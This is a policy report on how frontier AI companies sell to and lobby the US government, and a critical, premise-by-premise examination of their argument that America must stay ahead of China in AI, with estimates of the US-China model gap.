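# Frontier AI developers, the US government and the argument about beating China

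## The companies, the agencies and the ways government buys AI

A handful of companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These frontier developers sell to the US government, lobby it over the rules they work under, and depend on its decisions about electricity and chips. Their executives often tell officials that the United States, or democracies as a group, must stay ahead of China in AI, and that a particular policy or purchase would help. Officials and members of Congress who have no AI to sell also make this claim, which this report calls the China argument. It therefore takes some work to tell whether the companies persuaded the government or merely agreed with it, starting with who the parties are and how a company's model reaches government users.

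### The companies and what they want

Five American developers matter most. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes Claude, and Google makes Gemini. Elon Musk's xAI makes Grok. Musk merged xAI with his rocket company SpaceX in 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (2026), so recent government announcements name SpaceX or "Starshield AI" as Grok's supplier. Meta, which owns Facebook, became known in AI for Llama, a family of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

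Other firms supply these five or act as intermediaries between them and the government. Nvidia designs most of the advanced chips that provide compute, the computing power used to train and run models. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft, Google and Oracle rent out compute. Palantir, a data analytics company, builds other companies' models into the software it sells to the military.

Developers want to sell to the government, which is a big customer. The Pentagon alone has a workforce of about 3 million, and Fortune (2026) reported at the start of September that its in-house AI platform had 1.7 million users, though that figure doesn't measure how often they use it. Developers also want power and sites for data centers, a steady supply of chips, and rules that are light or, failing that, the same everywhere. This is why they are interested in preemption, a federal law or order that overrides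 state laws on the same subject. They also want protection from rivals, especially Chinese ones. That can mean export controls, which are US rules that restrict the sale of listed technology such as advanced chips to certain countries, or action against distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities cheaply.

These interests do not all line up. Nvidia earns money on every chip it can sell abroad, while a developer that competes with Chinese labs may do better if those labs cannot buy the chips. Both can appeal to American leadership. When a company makes the China argument, then, it helps to look at which policy it has attached to the argument and what it stands to earn from that policy. (A claim can serve the speaker's interests and still be true.)

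Governments want capable AI, an edge over other states, and control over what they buy. Lopez, in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, an article from the Pentagon's news service, quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth telling staff that by mastering AI "we will outpace our adversaries." To keep control, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, favors signing up many suppliers. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) quotes him calling it "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner."

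Critics doubt that adding suppliers is enough. Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, argue that the military has limited capacity to oversee the models and data pipelines that guide its operations because it mostly rents its AI. They want the government to rebuild its own expertise and accept the upfront cost. They seem right that this addresses a different problem from adding suppliers. Extra suppliers protect the Pentagon if one company withdraws, but they don't give its engineers the means to inspect or repair a model that somebody else owns.

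### The government bodies

The Pentagon is the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Its main AI office is the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which describes its job as speeding up the use of data and AI "from the boardroom to the battlefield" (CDAO, 2025). The office succeeded an AI center created in 2018, and its chief at first reported directly to the deputy secretary of defense. In August 2025 the Pentagon moved the office down a level, placing it under Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls this "an effective demotion" and quotes the earlier center's first director, Jack Shanahan, who thought the move would signal to the force that AI was not a priority. Supporters said it would bring research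 and deployment together. The Pentagon's AI purchases over the following year show little sign that it lost interest.

The Commerce Department writes and enforces export controls through its Bureau of Industry and Security. It also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy advises the president and helps to write national strategy. It buys almost nothing itself, but other agencies draw on White House strategy. The Pentagon's memo moving CDAO and the GSA announcement that same month, which opened the civilian government's catalogue to frontier models, both cited the AI Action Plan, the administration's July 2025 strategy.

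The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates purchases on behalf of other agencies. Congress passes the laws and budgets and can investigate how agencies use them, but its instructions leave agencies some leeway. Its defense law for fiscal year 2024 required the head of the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, to report directly to the secretary of defense. The War Department's *Overhaul of the DoW's Innovation Ecosystem* describes a later reorganization that put the unit "operationally" under the chief technology officer anyway.

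### Buying the model

A model can enter the government through a prototype agreement or through a catalogue.

The Pentagon uses prototype agreements to try new things. Ordinary federal contracts follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a long rulebook with standard terms and special accounting requirements. A prototype agreement, officially an "other transaction agreement," is exempt from that rulebook, so the two sides negotiate their own terms. According to *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a Government Accountability Office audit for Congress, this attracts companies that would otherwise stay away because they fear losing intellectual property or having to build a separate accounting system for one customer. But these agreements also give the Pentagon less information about contractors' costs and reduce accountability. Pentagon commitments through them grew from $1.8 billion in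 fiscal 2016 to over $18 billion in fiscal 2024, and in March 2025 Hegseth made them the default for the Pentagon's software acquisition track.

Most agreements meet the law's conditions because a "nontraditional defense contractor" does a significant part of the work. The label can apply to large companies as well as start-ups, and GAO's list of the largest recipients includes Microsoft as a nontraditional contractor.

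The prototype is often valuable to a company because of the contract that can follow it. Defense Acquisition University's *Prototype Other Transactions*, an official guide for Pentagon buyers, explains that the Pentagon may award follow-on production work with no new competition if it chose the prototype company competitively, the company completed the prototype successfully, and the original agreement provided for the possibility. The standard for success is not demanding, since an official can find it in a "particularly favorable or unexpected result."

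It is hard to know how often this happens. GAO checked 48 awards that the Pentagon had reported to Congress as standard production contracts growing out of prototypes, and found that only seven fit that description.

Agreements above $500 million require an under secretary's written decision and 30 days' notice to Congress. The threshold applies to each agreement separately, so four agreements of $200 million, the size of those the Pentagon announced with frontier developers in July 2025, fall below it even though they total $800 million.

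Figures like that $200 million are contract ceilings, the most the government may spend under a contract. They are better evidence of what officials were prepared to consider than of what they bought. The government commits money only through an obligation, which USAspending's *Federal Spending Guide* (2023) defines as a promise to spend, and pays it only through an outlay. Obligations can fall far below the ceiling. The Army gave Microsoft an agreement worth up to $21.9 billion for augmented-reality headsets, but cut the program back after technical problems and had obligated about $1.4 billion by April 2025. The ceiling was more than fifteen times that amount, so it would have been a poor estimate of Microsoft's revenue from the agreement.

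Agencies can buy more simply through GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a standing contract for ordering goods and services from pre-approved vendors. Because the terms are already set, an agency can skip what Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Get Approval for Civilian Contracts* (2025) describes as months of negotiation. GSA added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to the schedule in August 2025.

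In addition to the catalogue, GSA runs OneGov, a program in which it bargains for the whole government at once. The first OneGov AI deals let agencies try models before committing to a lengthy purchase. As those offers expire, agencies start to pay based on use. A 27-month agreement with OpenAI, which GSA expected to take effect on October 1, 2026, charges agencies half price for what they use, with no minimum order. GSA credits its AI deals with about $1.4 billion in savings, but that figure depends heavily on what agencies would otherwise have paid or bought.

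### Getting it approved and running

After an agency orders a model, someone has to approve the model's security before staff can use it. For civilian agencies the common check is FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, which reviews cloud services at Low, Moderate or High levels according to how much harm a breach could do. The review is meant to be done once. After ChatGPT's business version and programming interface passed at the Moderate level in April 2026, OpenAI (2026) told agencies that they could reuse the evidence, though each agency still makes its own decision.

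The administration has tried to speed up these reviews. A newer process, FedRAMP 20x, drops the requirement that an agency sponsor each AI service before its review can begin. In August 2025 FedRAMP (2025) began giving priority to chat services for federal workers if, among other conditions, they were available through GSA's catalogue and had either shown demand from at least five large agencies or been recommended by the government's council of chief information officers. ChatGPT's business version was the first on the list, with a target of finishing at the Low level by early November. At the end of December, GSA's *AI in Action* (2025) still listed the first three such approvals as a month away.

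The Pentagon grades cloud services by "Impact Level." Its Defense Information Systems Agency writes the security requirements, as Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 5 (IL5)* explains, and a service that meets them receives a provisional authorization that other military users can rely on. Level 5 covers sensitive but unclassified information, Level 6 covers secret data, and "Level 7" is a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems. A model cleared for Level 5 can help with travel forms and logistics plans, but it must clear Level 6 before it can handle secret intelligence.

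The military uses these models through the Pentagon's own portal or through a contractor's product. The portal, GenAI.mil, opened in December 2025 with Gemini and added ChatGPT and Grok the following August. Claude reached classified networks inside Palantir's Maven software, which the military uses to combine intelligence and pick targets. Toh and Mullins point out that taxpayers funded Maven's development but Palantir owns it and licenses it back to the government. A soldier using such a product may depend on three companies: the developer, the platform owner and the cloud provider.

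The last question is what the user may do with the model. A developer's usage policy sets contract terms that rule out certain uses. A government buyer may respond with an "any lawful use" clause, which removes those limits and lets it use the model for anything the law allows. GSA proposed such terms for civilian contracts in its draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* warned that the draft would override any conflicting commercial terms, and that a 200-person company selling a document tool would have to vouch for an AI supplier whose standard terms it had no power to change. A June revision backed away from the broad license, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). It also replaced a proposed ban on foreign-made AI components with a preference for models from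 US companies. The Pentagon has been less flexible, and its dispute with Anthropic over this kind of clause ended up in court.

### Telling influence from agreement

Political scientists have long found lobbying influence hard to measure. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür 2008) distinguishes three ways to measure it: tracing how a decision came about, asking people who they think had influence, and comparing the outcome with what each group wanted. Each can mislead when used alone. Comparing outcomes gives a lobby credit for every decision it happens to like, participants have reasons to exaggerate or play down their part, and tracing a decision requires records that are often private.

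A combination does better. There is a good case that a company's argument shaped a policy when four things hold:

1. The policy repeats what the company asked for, preferably in its details and not just its general direction.
2. The policy came after the request.
3. Officials cite the company's reason when they explain the policy.
4. No other cause explains the policy as well.

The last condition is the most important and the hardest to meet. The China argument is so common in Washington that it is hard to tell where an official who repeats it got it. In May 2026 the War Department announced agreements with eight technology companies and said they all "share the conviction" that American leadership in AI is indispensable to national security. The department could have said this because the companies' lobbying had succeeded or because both sides had always agreed. Agencies also have more ordinary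 reasons to buy AI. OpenAI advertises a Pennsylvania pilot in which state employees reported saving about 105 minutes a day on routine tasks, and an agency that believed this figure would have reason enough to buy without the China argument.

The tests can also miss real influence. Private meetings leave little trace, and people move between government and the companies. Joe Larson, OpenAI's head of government business, is a former senior Pentagon official. If a policy fails the tests, the public evidence that a company influenced it is weak, but the company may still have influenced it.

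Suppose the director of a customs agency gives a speech calling for the agency to screen cargo with AI because China already does, and later puts such a system in the budget. Two years after the speech, and a few months after the budget, a developer publishes a paper in March urging the same thing for the same reason. The agency orders the system in June. It would very probably have done so without the paper, though a reporter might reasonably write that the company got its way, since its request came before the order and matched it. If the contract also ran for ten years, a term that only the developer had ever proposed, that would be decent evidence that the developer influenced the length of the contract, but it wouldn't be evidence that the developer influenced the decision to buy.

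## The argument for beating China, premise by premise

Officials usually encounter the argument for beating China as a sentence or two in a speech or letter. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have also written longer versions, which are more useful because they show which steps the conclusion depends on. A reader can accept most of those steps and still reject the policy the argument recommends.

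Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written the most about this argument. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he proposed an "entente," a coalition of democracies that would gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, even if only a temporary one, by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly, and keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use military superiority as the stick and, as the carrot, share the benefits of AI with countries that backed its strategy for promoting democracy. Eventually, even its worst adversaries would be better off giving up the contest. Amodei called this his "current guess" at the best approach and warned that it would be very difficult.

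In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivaled good American ones at a much lower reported cost, and some commentators concluded that chip controls weren't working. Amodei replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the release made the controls more important. A year later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he discussed the contest with China alongside several other dangers from AI, including misuse by democratic governments. In May 2026 Anthropic turned the argument into a policy paper, *2028*, which describes two ways the world could look in that year. In one, the government has tightened export controls and disrupted distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, it hasn't, and Chinese labs are only a few months behind.

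Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had made a shorter case in the Washington Post in July 2024. He wrote that either the United States and its allies would lead in AI and spread its benefits, or authoritarian governments would use it to cement their power. *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’ will defeat ‘authoritarian AI’* (Ma, 2024) quotes him as saying there is "no third option."

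Put together, these texts contain six premises:

1. AI will soon decide which countries hold military and political power.
2. If authoritarian governments lead in AI, they will entrench repression.
3. China is close behind the United States.
4. Policy can widen the gap.
5. Building the best models isn't enough, so governments and militaries must also adopt them.
6. A large lead makes it easier to develop AI safely.

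### AI will soon decide who holds power

Amodei defines powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone on tasks that take days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies, each working at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter." In January 2026 he thought it might be one or two years away, though it could be considerably further off. In its paper, Anthropic expects it to arrive by 2028.

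Amodei doubts that other countries could defend themselves if only one country's military had such a system. He imagines swarms of armed drones and AI that can break into almost any computer. The best evidence so far comes from computer security. Anthropic points to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave to selected partners in April 2026. With its help, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. A model that finds security flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers, and if a Chinese lab had built it first, the Chinese government would have had first use of it. Anthropic is describing its own product, but the point about attackers doesn't depend on the company's good faith. The evidence from computer security doesn't tell us much about drones or submarines.

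The strongest support for this premise is the idea that AI can help build its successor. If it can, a country that is slightly ahead may pull further ahead with each generation, and Amodei worries about a "runaway advantage" that nobody else can overcome. Much of the disagreement about the China argument is over whether AI will work this way or be more like electricity, which made every country that adopted it richer. If it is like electricity, arriving a year late would be inconvenient but not catastrophic.

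Nuclear weapons are a problem for the premise, since it is hard to conquer a country that can retaliate with them. Amodei replies that powerful AI might locate nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. He concedes that none of this may be feasible, but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on the deterrent. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers on the pursuit of AI with broadly human-level abilities, presents experts' differing views on whether such AI would change the nuclear balance or mainly give more people destructive capabilities. If it mainly gives more people those capabilities, a lead over China would offer less protection than Amodei hopes, because much of the danger would come from elsewhere.

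### An authoritarian lead would entrench repression

Dictators need police, soldiers and censors, and some of those people will refuse the worst orders. Amodei argues that AI would remove this limit. A government could have drones follow every citizen, read all electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with it. It could also give each person an AI companion that shapes their opinions over years. Both texts treat the Chinese Communist Party as the main threat because the Chinese government already runs a high-tech surveillance state, a point Anthropic stresses. According to Ma, Altman's op-ed adds that if authoritarian governments led in AI, they could force American companies to hand over user data.

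This is a plausible account of how repression could get worse, but it only weakly supports the case for staying ahead. Amodei points out that even if neither side could overpower the other, each government could still use its AI to repress its own people. An American lead wouldn't change that. If Chinese models were 18 months behind, the Chinese police would still get a given surveillance tool, 18 months later than they otherwise might. To protect people inside China, the democracies would have to keep powerful AI away from Beijing for much longer, or use their lead to force or bargain for changes in how it governs. The 2024 essay includes such a bargain. Anthropic's 2026 paper mostly leaves it out, although Anthropic hopes that a lead would give the United States leverage over Beijing.

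Critics also object to the choice between two blocs. 404 Media, in *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important*, argued that an American AI dystopia and a Chinese one aren't the only options. The left-wing magazine Current Affairs called Amodei's view of good democracies and bad autocracies "shockingly simplistic," and attacked him for giving more power to an American military whose president had just invaded another country. That is a little unfair to the essay. Amodei ranks democracies with advanced AI second among the actors he fears, after the Chinese Communist Party, and AI companies fourth. He also writes that safeguards against government abuse are already eroding in some democracies. But he concludes that democracies should be armed anyway, within limits, so his argument depends heavily on whether those limits hold.

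### China is close behind

The argument assumes that Chinese labs are close behind American ones. If they were five years behind, there would be little urgency, and if they had caught up, there would be no lead to defend. In January 2025 Amodei judged that DeepSeek had roughly matched American models 7 to 10 months older. He thought its low cost was about what should have been expected, because the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year. Anthropic's 2026 paper puts American models "at least several months" ahead but calls such estimates uncertain. It says Chinese labs have talented researchers but have stayed close by getting American chips through loopholes and by distilling American models.

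A country can be close behind in AI without competing for the same goal. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) considered the dangers of talking about a race as well as those of an actual race. They worried that developers would cut corners on safety and governance and that the risk of conflict would grow, and they looked for other ways to frame the technology that would encourage cooperation.

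Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh now calls the story of a race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling, according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 Transformer article based on a paper he co-wrote. On this view, Chinese leaders have mostly treated AI as a tool for economic growth. But if American leaders keep announcing that the winner will dominate the world, Beijing may decide that it should try to win.

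Some anecdotal evidence supports this. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said that line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. The remark illustrates how the mechanism would work, but one remark can't establish that Beijing changed its strategy.

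The companies can reasonably reply that Silicon Valley did not invent the rivalry, since American alarm dates from 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Amodei also thinks competition is the default between two hostile states when the technology is this valuable. Ó hÉigeartaigh's objection seriously weakens the claim that China is racing toward artificial general intelligence, but it has much less force against the narrower claim that Chinese companies make strong models and that the Chinese military buys them.

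### Policy can widen the gap

Amodei's case for export controls starts from his prediction that AI surpassing almost all humans at almost everything will require millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. He argued that smugglers can hide a billion dollars' worth of trade but can't easily hide a hundred billion. In his view, if China cannot get millions of chips, the world will be "unipolar" for a time, and only the United States and its allies will have such AI. If China can get them, the world will be "bipolar," and he feared that China would then pull ahead by putting more of its talent, money and industrial capacity into military uses.

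Besides chip controls, Anthropic wants the government to stop chip smuggling, keep Chinese labs from using American chips in foreign data centers, tighten controls on chipmaking equipment, punish distillation, and help American companies sell AI abroad. It cites an estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

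Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues instead that controls may speed up Chinese progress, because engineers who are short of chips learn to use them more efficiently, and that controls cost American companies sales. Anthropic answers that efficiency multiplies compute and doesn't replace it. Researchers also need chips to run the experiments that lead to efficient methods. Amodei added that DeepSeek wasn't much shorter of chips than its American rivals, so scarcity probably wasn't what made it inventive. Anthropic's argument seems right as far as it goes, since a lab with ten times the chips can copy a rival's published method and use it with ten times the compute. Whether the government can enforce the controls is a separate question, and the record on enforcement is mixed.

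### Illustration: from a compute ratio to a lead in months

Anthropic says tighter controls and less distillation could produce a lead of 12 to 24 months. It also cites a study estimating that, if the United States strengthens its restrictions, it will have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. A simple formula shows how the two figures might relate.

Suppose that a model's ability depends only on compute, that the United States has R times as much compute as China, and that compute in both countries grows by a factor of g each year. China reaches today's American level once its own compute has multiplied by R. Therefore:

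lead in months = 12 × ln(R) / ln(g)

With R at 11 and compute growing 4.5-fold a year, the lead is about 19 months. If compute grows only 2.5-fold a year, the lead is about 31 months, because China takes longer to multiply its compute by 11. Both growth rates are illustrative assumptions. The faster rate gives a lead within Anthropic's range and the slower rate gives a longer one, so the company's claim is not exaggerated by this measure.

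The formula fits the present less well. If "several months" means about six, this implies a ratio of only 2.1 at the faster growth rate and 1.6 at the slower one. Anthropic's comparison of Huawei with Nvidia implies a ratio of 25 in chip production. Some of the difference must come from American chips that Chinese companies use, and some probably comes from distillation and good engineering. This is Anthropic's own explanation, and it means the promised lead depends on closing channels the government has so far failed to close.

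The biggest omission is efficiency. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. A 2020 paper by Amodei's team put the gain from better algorithms at 1.68-fold a year, and by January 2025 he guessed that the full figure was about fourfold. If both countries get these gains at the same time, the follower catches up with any given model sooner:

| Yearly growth in compute | Compute alone | With 1.68-fold efficiency gains | With 4-fold efficiency gains |
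|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5-fold | 19 months | 14 months | 10 months |
| 2.5-fold | 31 months | 20 months | 12 months |

The last column probably understates the lead. Amodei's fourfold guess seems to include better hardware, which may already be part of the growth in compute. American labs also keep many of their methods secret, and if they use their extra compute to discover better ones, the lead could be longer than the formula gives. Anthropic expects this to happen as AI does more of the research.

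The formula also treats each country as a single developer. American companies each hold only part of the country's chips, and they use many of them to serve customers instead of training new models. China could in principle pool its chips in one project, although Transformer reports no concerted move by Beijing to do so.

A lead measured in months also raises the question of what the United States is racing toward. Anthropic concedes that the word "race" gives the false impression of a finish line, and describes an ongoing contest for advantage instead. Without a finish line, the United States must keep working to maintain a 19-month lead, and a company can defend almost any purchase, in any year, as necessary to stay ahead. Yet Anthropic also hopes, in the same paper, to "lock in" the lead during a brief window, and Amodei has written that a temporary lead might become a durable one. Those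 hopes make sense if AI can rapidly improve itself, because then there is something like a finish line, even if nobody can say where it is. If AI can't do that, the urgency is harder to justify.

### The companies attach different policies to the same danger

Industry leaders agree that America should win but disagree about what winning requires. Anthropic wants to keep chips from China even when the president would allow their sale. In January 2026, as the administration moved to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips there, Amodei compared such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). Nvidia argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. David Sacks took a similar view as White House AI czar, defining winning as a world that runs on American technology. He thought it better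 for Chinese AI to depend on American chips than for China to build its own.

Altman put more weight on construction. His op-ed, *Who will control the future of AI?*, asked for many more data centers and power plants, better security against theft, clear rules on exports and foreign investment, and new international bodies to set norms. He also wanted developers in partner countries to have easy access to American open-weight models, and wrote that setting norms would require a continuing dialogue with China. GZERO Media, in *What Sam Altman wants from Washington*, detected an undertone that Washington should trust the industry to regulate itself.

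Meta has used the China argument mainly against regulation. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told the Senate in 2018 that restricting American work on technology such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In 2025 a Meta-funded group, the American Edge Project, ran advertisements about the race with China while the group's chief executive argued against a patchwork of state AI laws. Palantir's Alex Karp stresses military power and has argued that either "we own AI" or China and Russia do. Google has joined OpenAI and Anthropic in condemning distillation, which threatens any company that sells access to a leading model.

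Transformer, which collects many of these examples, suggests that some of the speakers are sincere and others want contracts, investment and lighter regulation. It cites a New Yorker report that Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded this was a sales pitch.

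Each recommended policy would help the company that recommends it, including the ban on chip sales that Anthropic wants. Anthropic has taken some political risk by disagreeing with the administration, though. Amodei reports that many people warned him this could lead to unfavorable treatment, and that Anthropic's valuation rose more than sixfold in the same year.

The critics also have ties to organizations involved in the debate. Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, has close links with Anthropic and also funded two research organizations that helped shape the Biden administration's thinking on China and AI. One of the two, RAND, produced the draft that Amodei credited for the idea of the entente. Officials should worry more that companies cite the same danger to argue both for selling chips to China and for banning the sales. Fear of China is therefore not enough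 to decide which policy is right. A company that makes the argument still has to explain how its proposal would widen the gap between the US and China.

### Governments and militaries must adopt AI

Anthropic divides the competition into four fronts: building the most capable models, adopting them at home, spreading them abroad, and staying politically stable while the economy changes. It considers capability the most important, but warns that China could make up for slightly weaker models by bringing them into its economy and security services faster. When Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, a company that sells to the Pentagon, he made a similar argument about the military, telling a House subcommittee that the country that integrates new technology into warfighting fastest wins.

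Some of this is common sense, since an army gains nothing from a model it doesn't use. The case for adopting AI quickly is weaker. Buying a model doesn't ensure that a government will use it well, and one that rushes to deploy an unreliable system may end up worse off than one that waits. The summary of Anthropic's paper calls for democracies to adopt AI faster, but the paper's three recommendations are about chips and equipment, distillation, and exports. None covers what American agencies should adopt or how.

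Military adoption can also create what international relations scholars call a security dilemma. One state takes steps it considers defensive, a rival can't distinguish them from preparations to attack, and the rival's response leaves both less safe. Amodei's essays would worry a Chinese general, because they call for the democracies to achieve military superiority and "contain" autocracies, and they suggest that powerful AI might undermine nuclear deterrence. Amodei means the point about deterrence as a reason to fear a Chinese lead, but it is equally a reason for China to fear an American one. A government that expects to lose its deterrent might steal the technology, sabotage it, or rush to build its own.

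Amodei has answered part of this. Soon after the DeepSeek essay, he told Jordan Schneider, host of the ChinaTalk podcast, that the two countries would race by default and that treaties might make things perhaps 10 percent safer. He has also written that the aim is to prevent Chinese military dominance, and that China should still share in AI's benefits for science and medicine. If he is right about the default, the United States could not end the race by holding back on its own. But a declared plan for superiority could still make the race faster and more military. The entente ends with adversaries giving up the competition in return for AI's benefits, and they would have to trust a much stronger coalition to deliver those benefits. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* argues that traditional arms control suits this technology badly, and its alternatives include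 an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

Amodei thinks democracies should use AI for national defense in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries." He treats domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda as entirely illegitimate, and he doesn't think existing law is enough to prevent them, at least in the United States. The government could probably record conversations in public places without violating the Constitution. In the past nobody could have sorted through all the recordings, but AI could transcribe them and work out who is loyal. He therefore supports new civil liberties laws and perhaps a constitutional amendment.

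He is less definite about fully autonomous weapons and AI that advises on strategy, because democracies have legitimate uses for both. He mainly fears having too few "fingers on the button," because a handful of people might be able to command an army of drones without the thousands who must cooperate in an army of soldiers. He wants caution, safeguards and perhaps oversight from branches of government other than the executive.

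The principle is sensible but hard to apply. An autonomous drone that defends Taiwan is much the same as one that patrols a restless city, so the limit has to cover how officials use a system as well as what they buy. Someone also has to enforce the limit. Until Congress passes the laws Amodei wants, a developer's main tool is its usage policy, which the government can refuse to sign. When companies tell officials that speed decides wars, they also make it harder to explain why the Pentagon should accept restrictions on its suppliers' products.

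### A large lead makes safety easier

Anthropic wants to win a race, though many people who worry about dangerous AI also worry about racing. Amodei's explanation is that a close race is the worst case. If the two countries are level, whichever pauses will fall behind, and American politicians will reject safety rules for fear of that. He told Schneider that the usual argument against such rules, that China would jump ahead if America slowed down, is "absolutely correct." But with a two-year lead, he suggested, the United States could spend six months making its systems safe and still be ahead.

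Export controls are central to the plan to use a lead for caution because they slow the follower down. A country can also extend its lead by building faster, but then it has less time to be careful. Altman's op-ed contains no such plan, though he argues that the world can minimize AI's risks only if the democratic vision prevails.

A six-month pause would leave American developers a comfortable margin if their lead were 24 months, and half their lead if it were 12. The present gap is several months, so the same pause might use up all of it. By Amodei's own reasoning, then, the American lead isn't yet long enough to allow the caution he considers necessary.

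Even with a lead, politicians may not want to slow down for safety. The legal and security publication Lawfare collects examples of officials using the race as a reason to avoid caution. Vice President JD Vance warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese-mediated AI. Senator Ted Cruz argued for beating China by out-innovating it, without burdening AI developers. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, ordering the military to integrate AI, wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment," where alignment means how well an AI system does what people want. None of them said how large a lead would be enough to slow down, and it's hard to see how they could when the race has no finish line.

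American companies also race one another. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled AI races, one between a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, and finds no meaningful regulation of either. A two-year lead over China would not stop OpenAI from worrying about Google. Amodei answers that a single law can bind all American developers, which is not possible between countries. This is a good answer in principle, but in the same essay he complains that American policymakers have largely rejected even modest proposals.

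The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, rejects the strategy outright and argues that it harms American security whatever one's ethics or geopolitics. A similar conclusion follows if nobody knows how to control a system smarter than its makers, because the country that builds one first would then be the first to lose control of it. Amodei takes this risk seriously but doesn't consider it proven. He told Schneider that people who want a pause should concentrate on producing evidence strong enough to convince two rival superpowers. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he called stopping or substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable," since authoritarian countries would continue. He thought the buffer created by chip controls could allow a slight slowdown at most.

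In Anthropic's good scenario for 2028, the American lead is large and still growing, democracies have time to set rules, and American labs are releasing models with sudden jumps in ability. The paper doesn't describe any of those labs using the lead to slow down and work on safety.

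## What China's government and AI companies are doing

The argument about beating China includes the factual claims that Chinese labs are only months behind American ones and that China is racing. Researchers can measure the gap between the labs reasonably well. Whether China is racing is harder to judge, because some Chinese companies want to build artificial general intelligence while their government talks mostly about factories and public services.

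### How far behind Chinese models are

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of ability. Every model at the top of that index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with lags ranging from four to 14 months. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026 on benchmarks in five domains and put it about eight months behind. DeepSeek's own technical paper put the lag at three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations analysis *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

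CAISI belongs to the department that enforces chip controls and may want the controls to look effective, while DeepSeek wants customers to think it is close to the leading US models. Their estimates still differ by only a few months, so four to eight months is a fair guess for the US lead in the spring of 2026. Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months, and the low end of that range is near the largest gap Epoch has recorded.

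Other estimates are in percentages, and they make China look closer. Stanford's annual AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), published in April. In June, Bloomberg Intelligence put it at a "record-low" 6 percent, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, gave a figure of about 3 percent and called it a record low. These estimates can't all be on the same scale, because the April figure is lower than both of the later figures described as records.

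A gap in percentage points can also shrink when Chinese models aren't catching up. Suppose they always match American scores eight months later, on a test with a maximum of 100. If American scores rise from 60 to 85 over eight months, Chinese models will end that period 25 points behind. If American scores rise from 95 to 98 over a later eight months, Chinese models will be only three points behind, though the delay is still eight months. Estimates in months are therefore more useful for a policy that aims to gain time.

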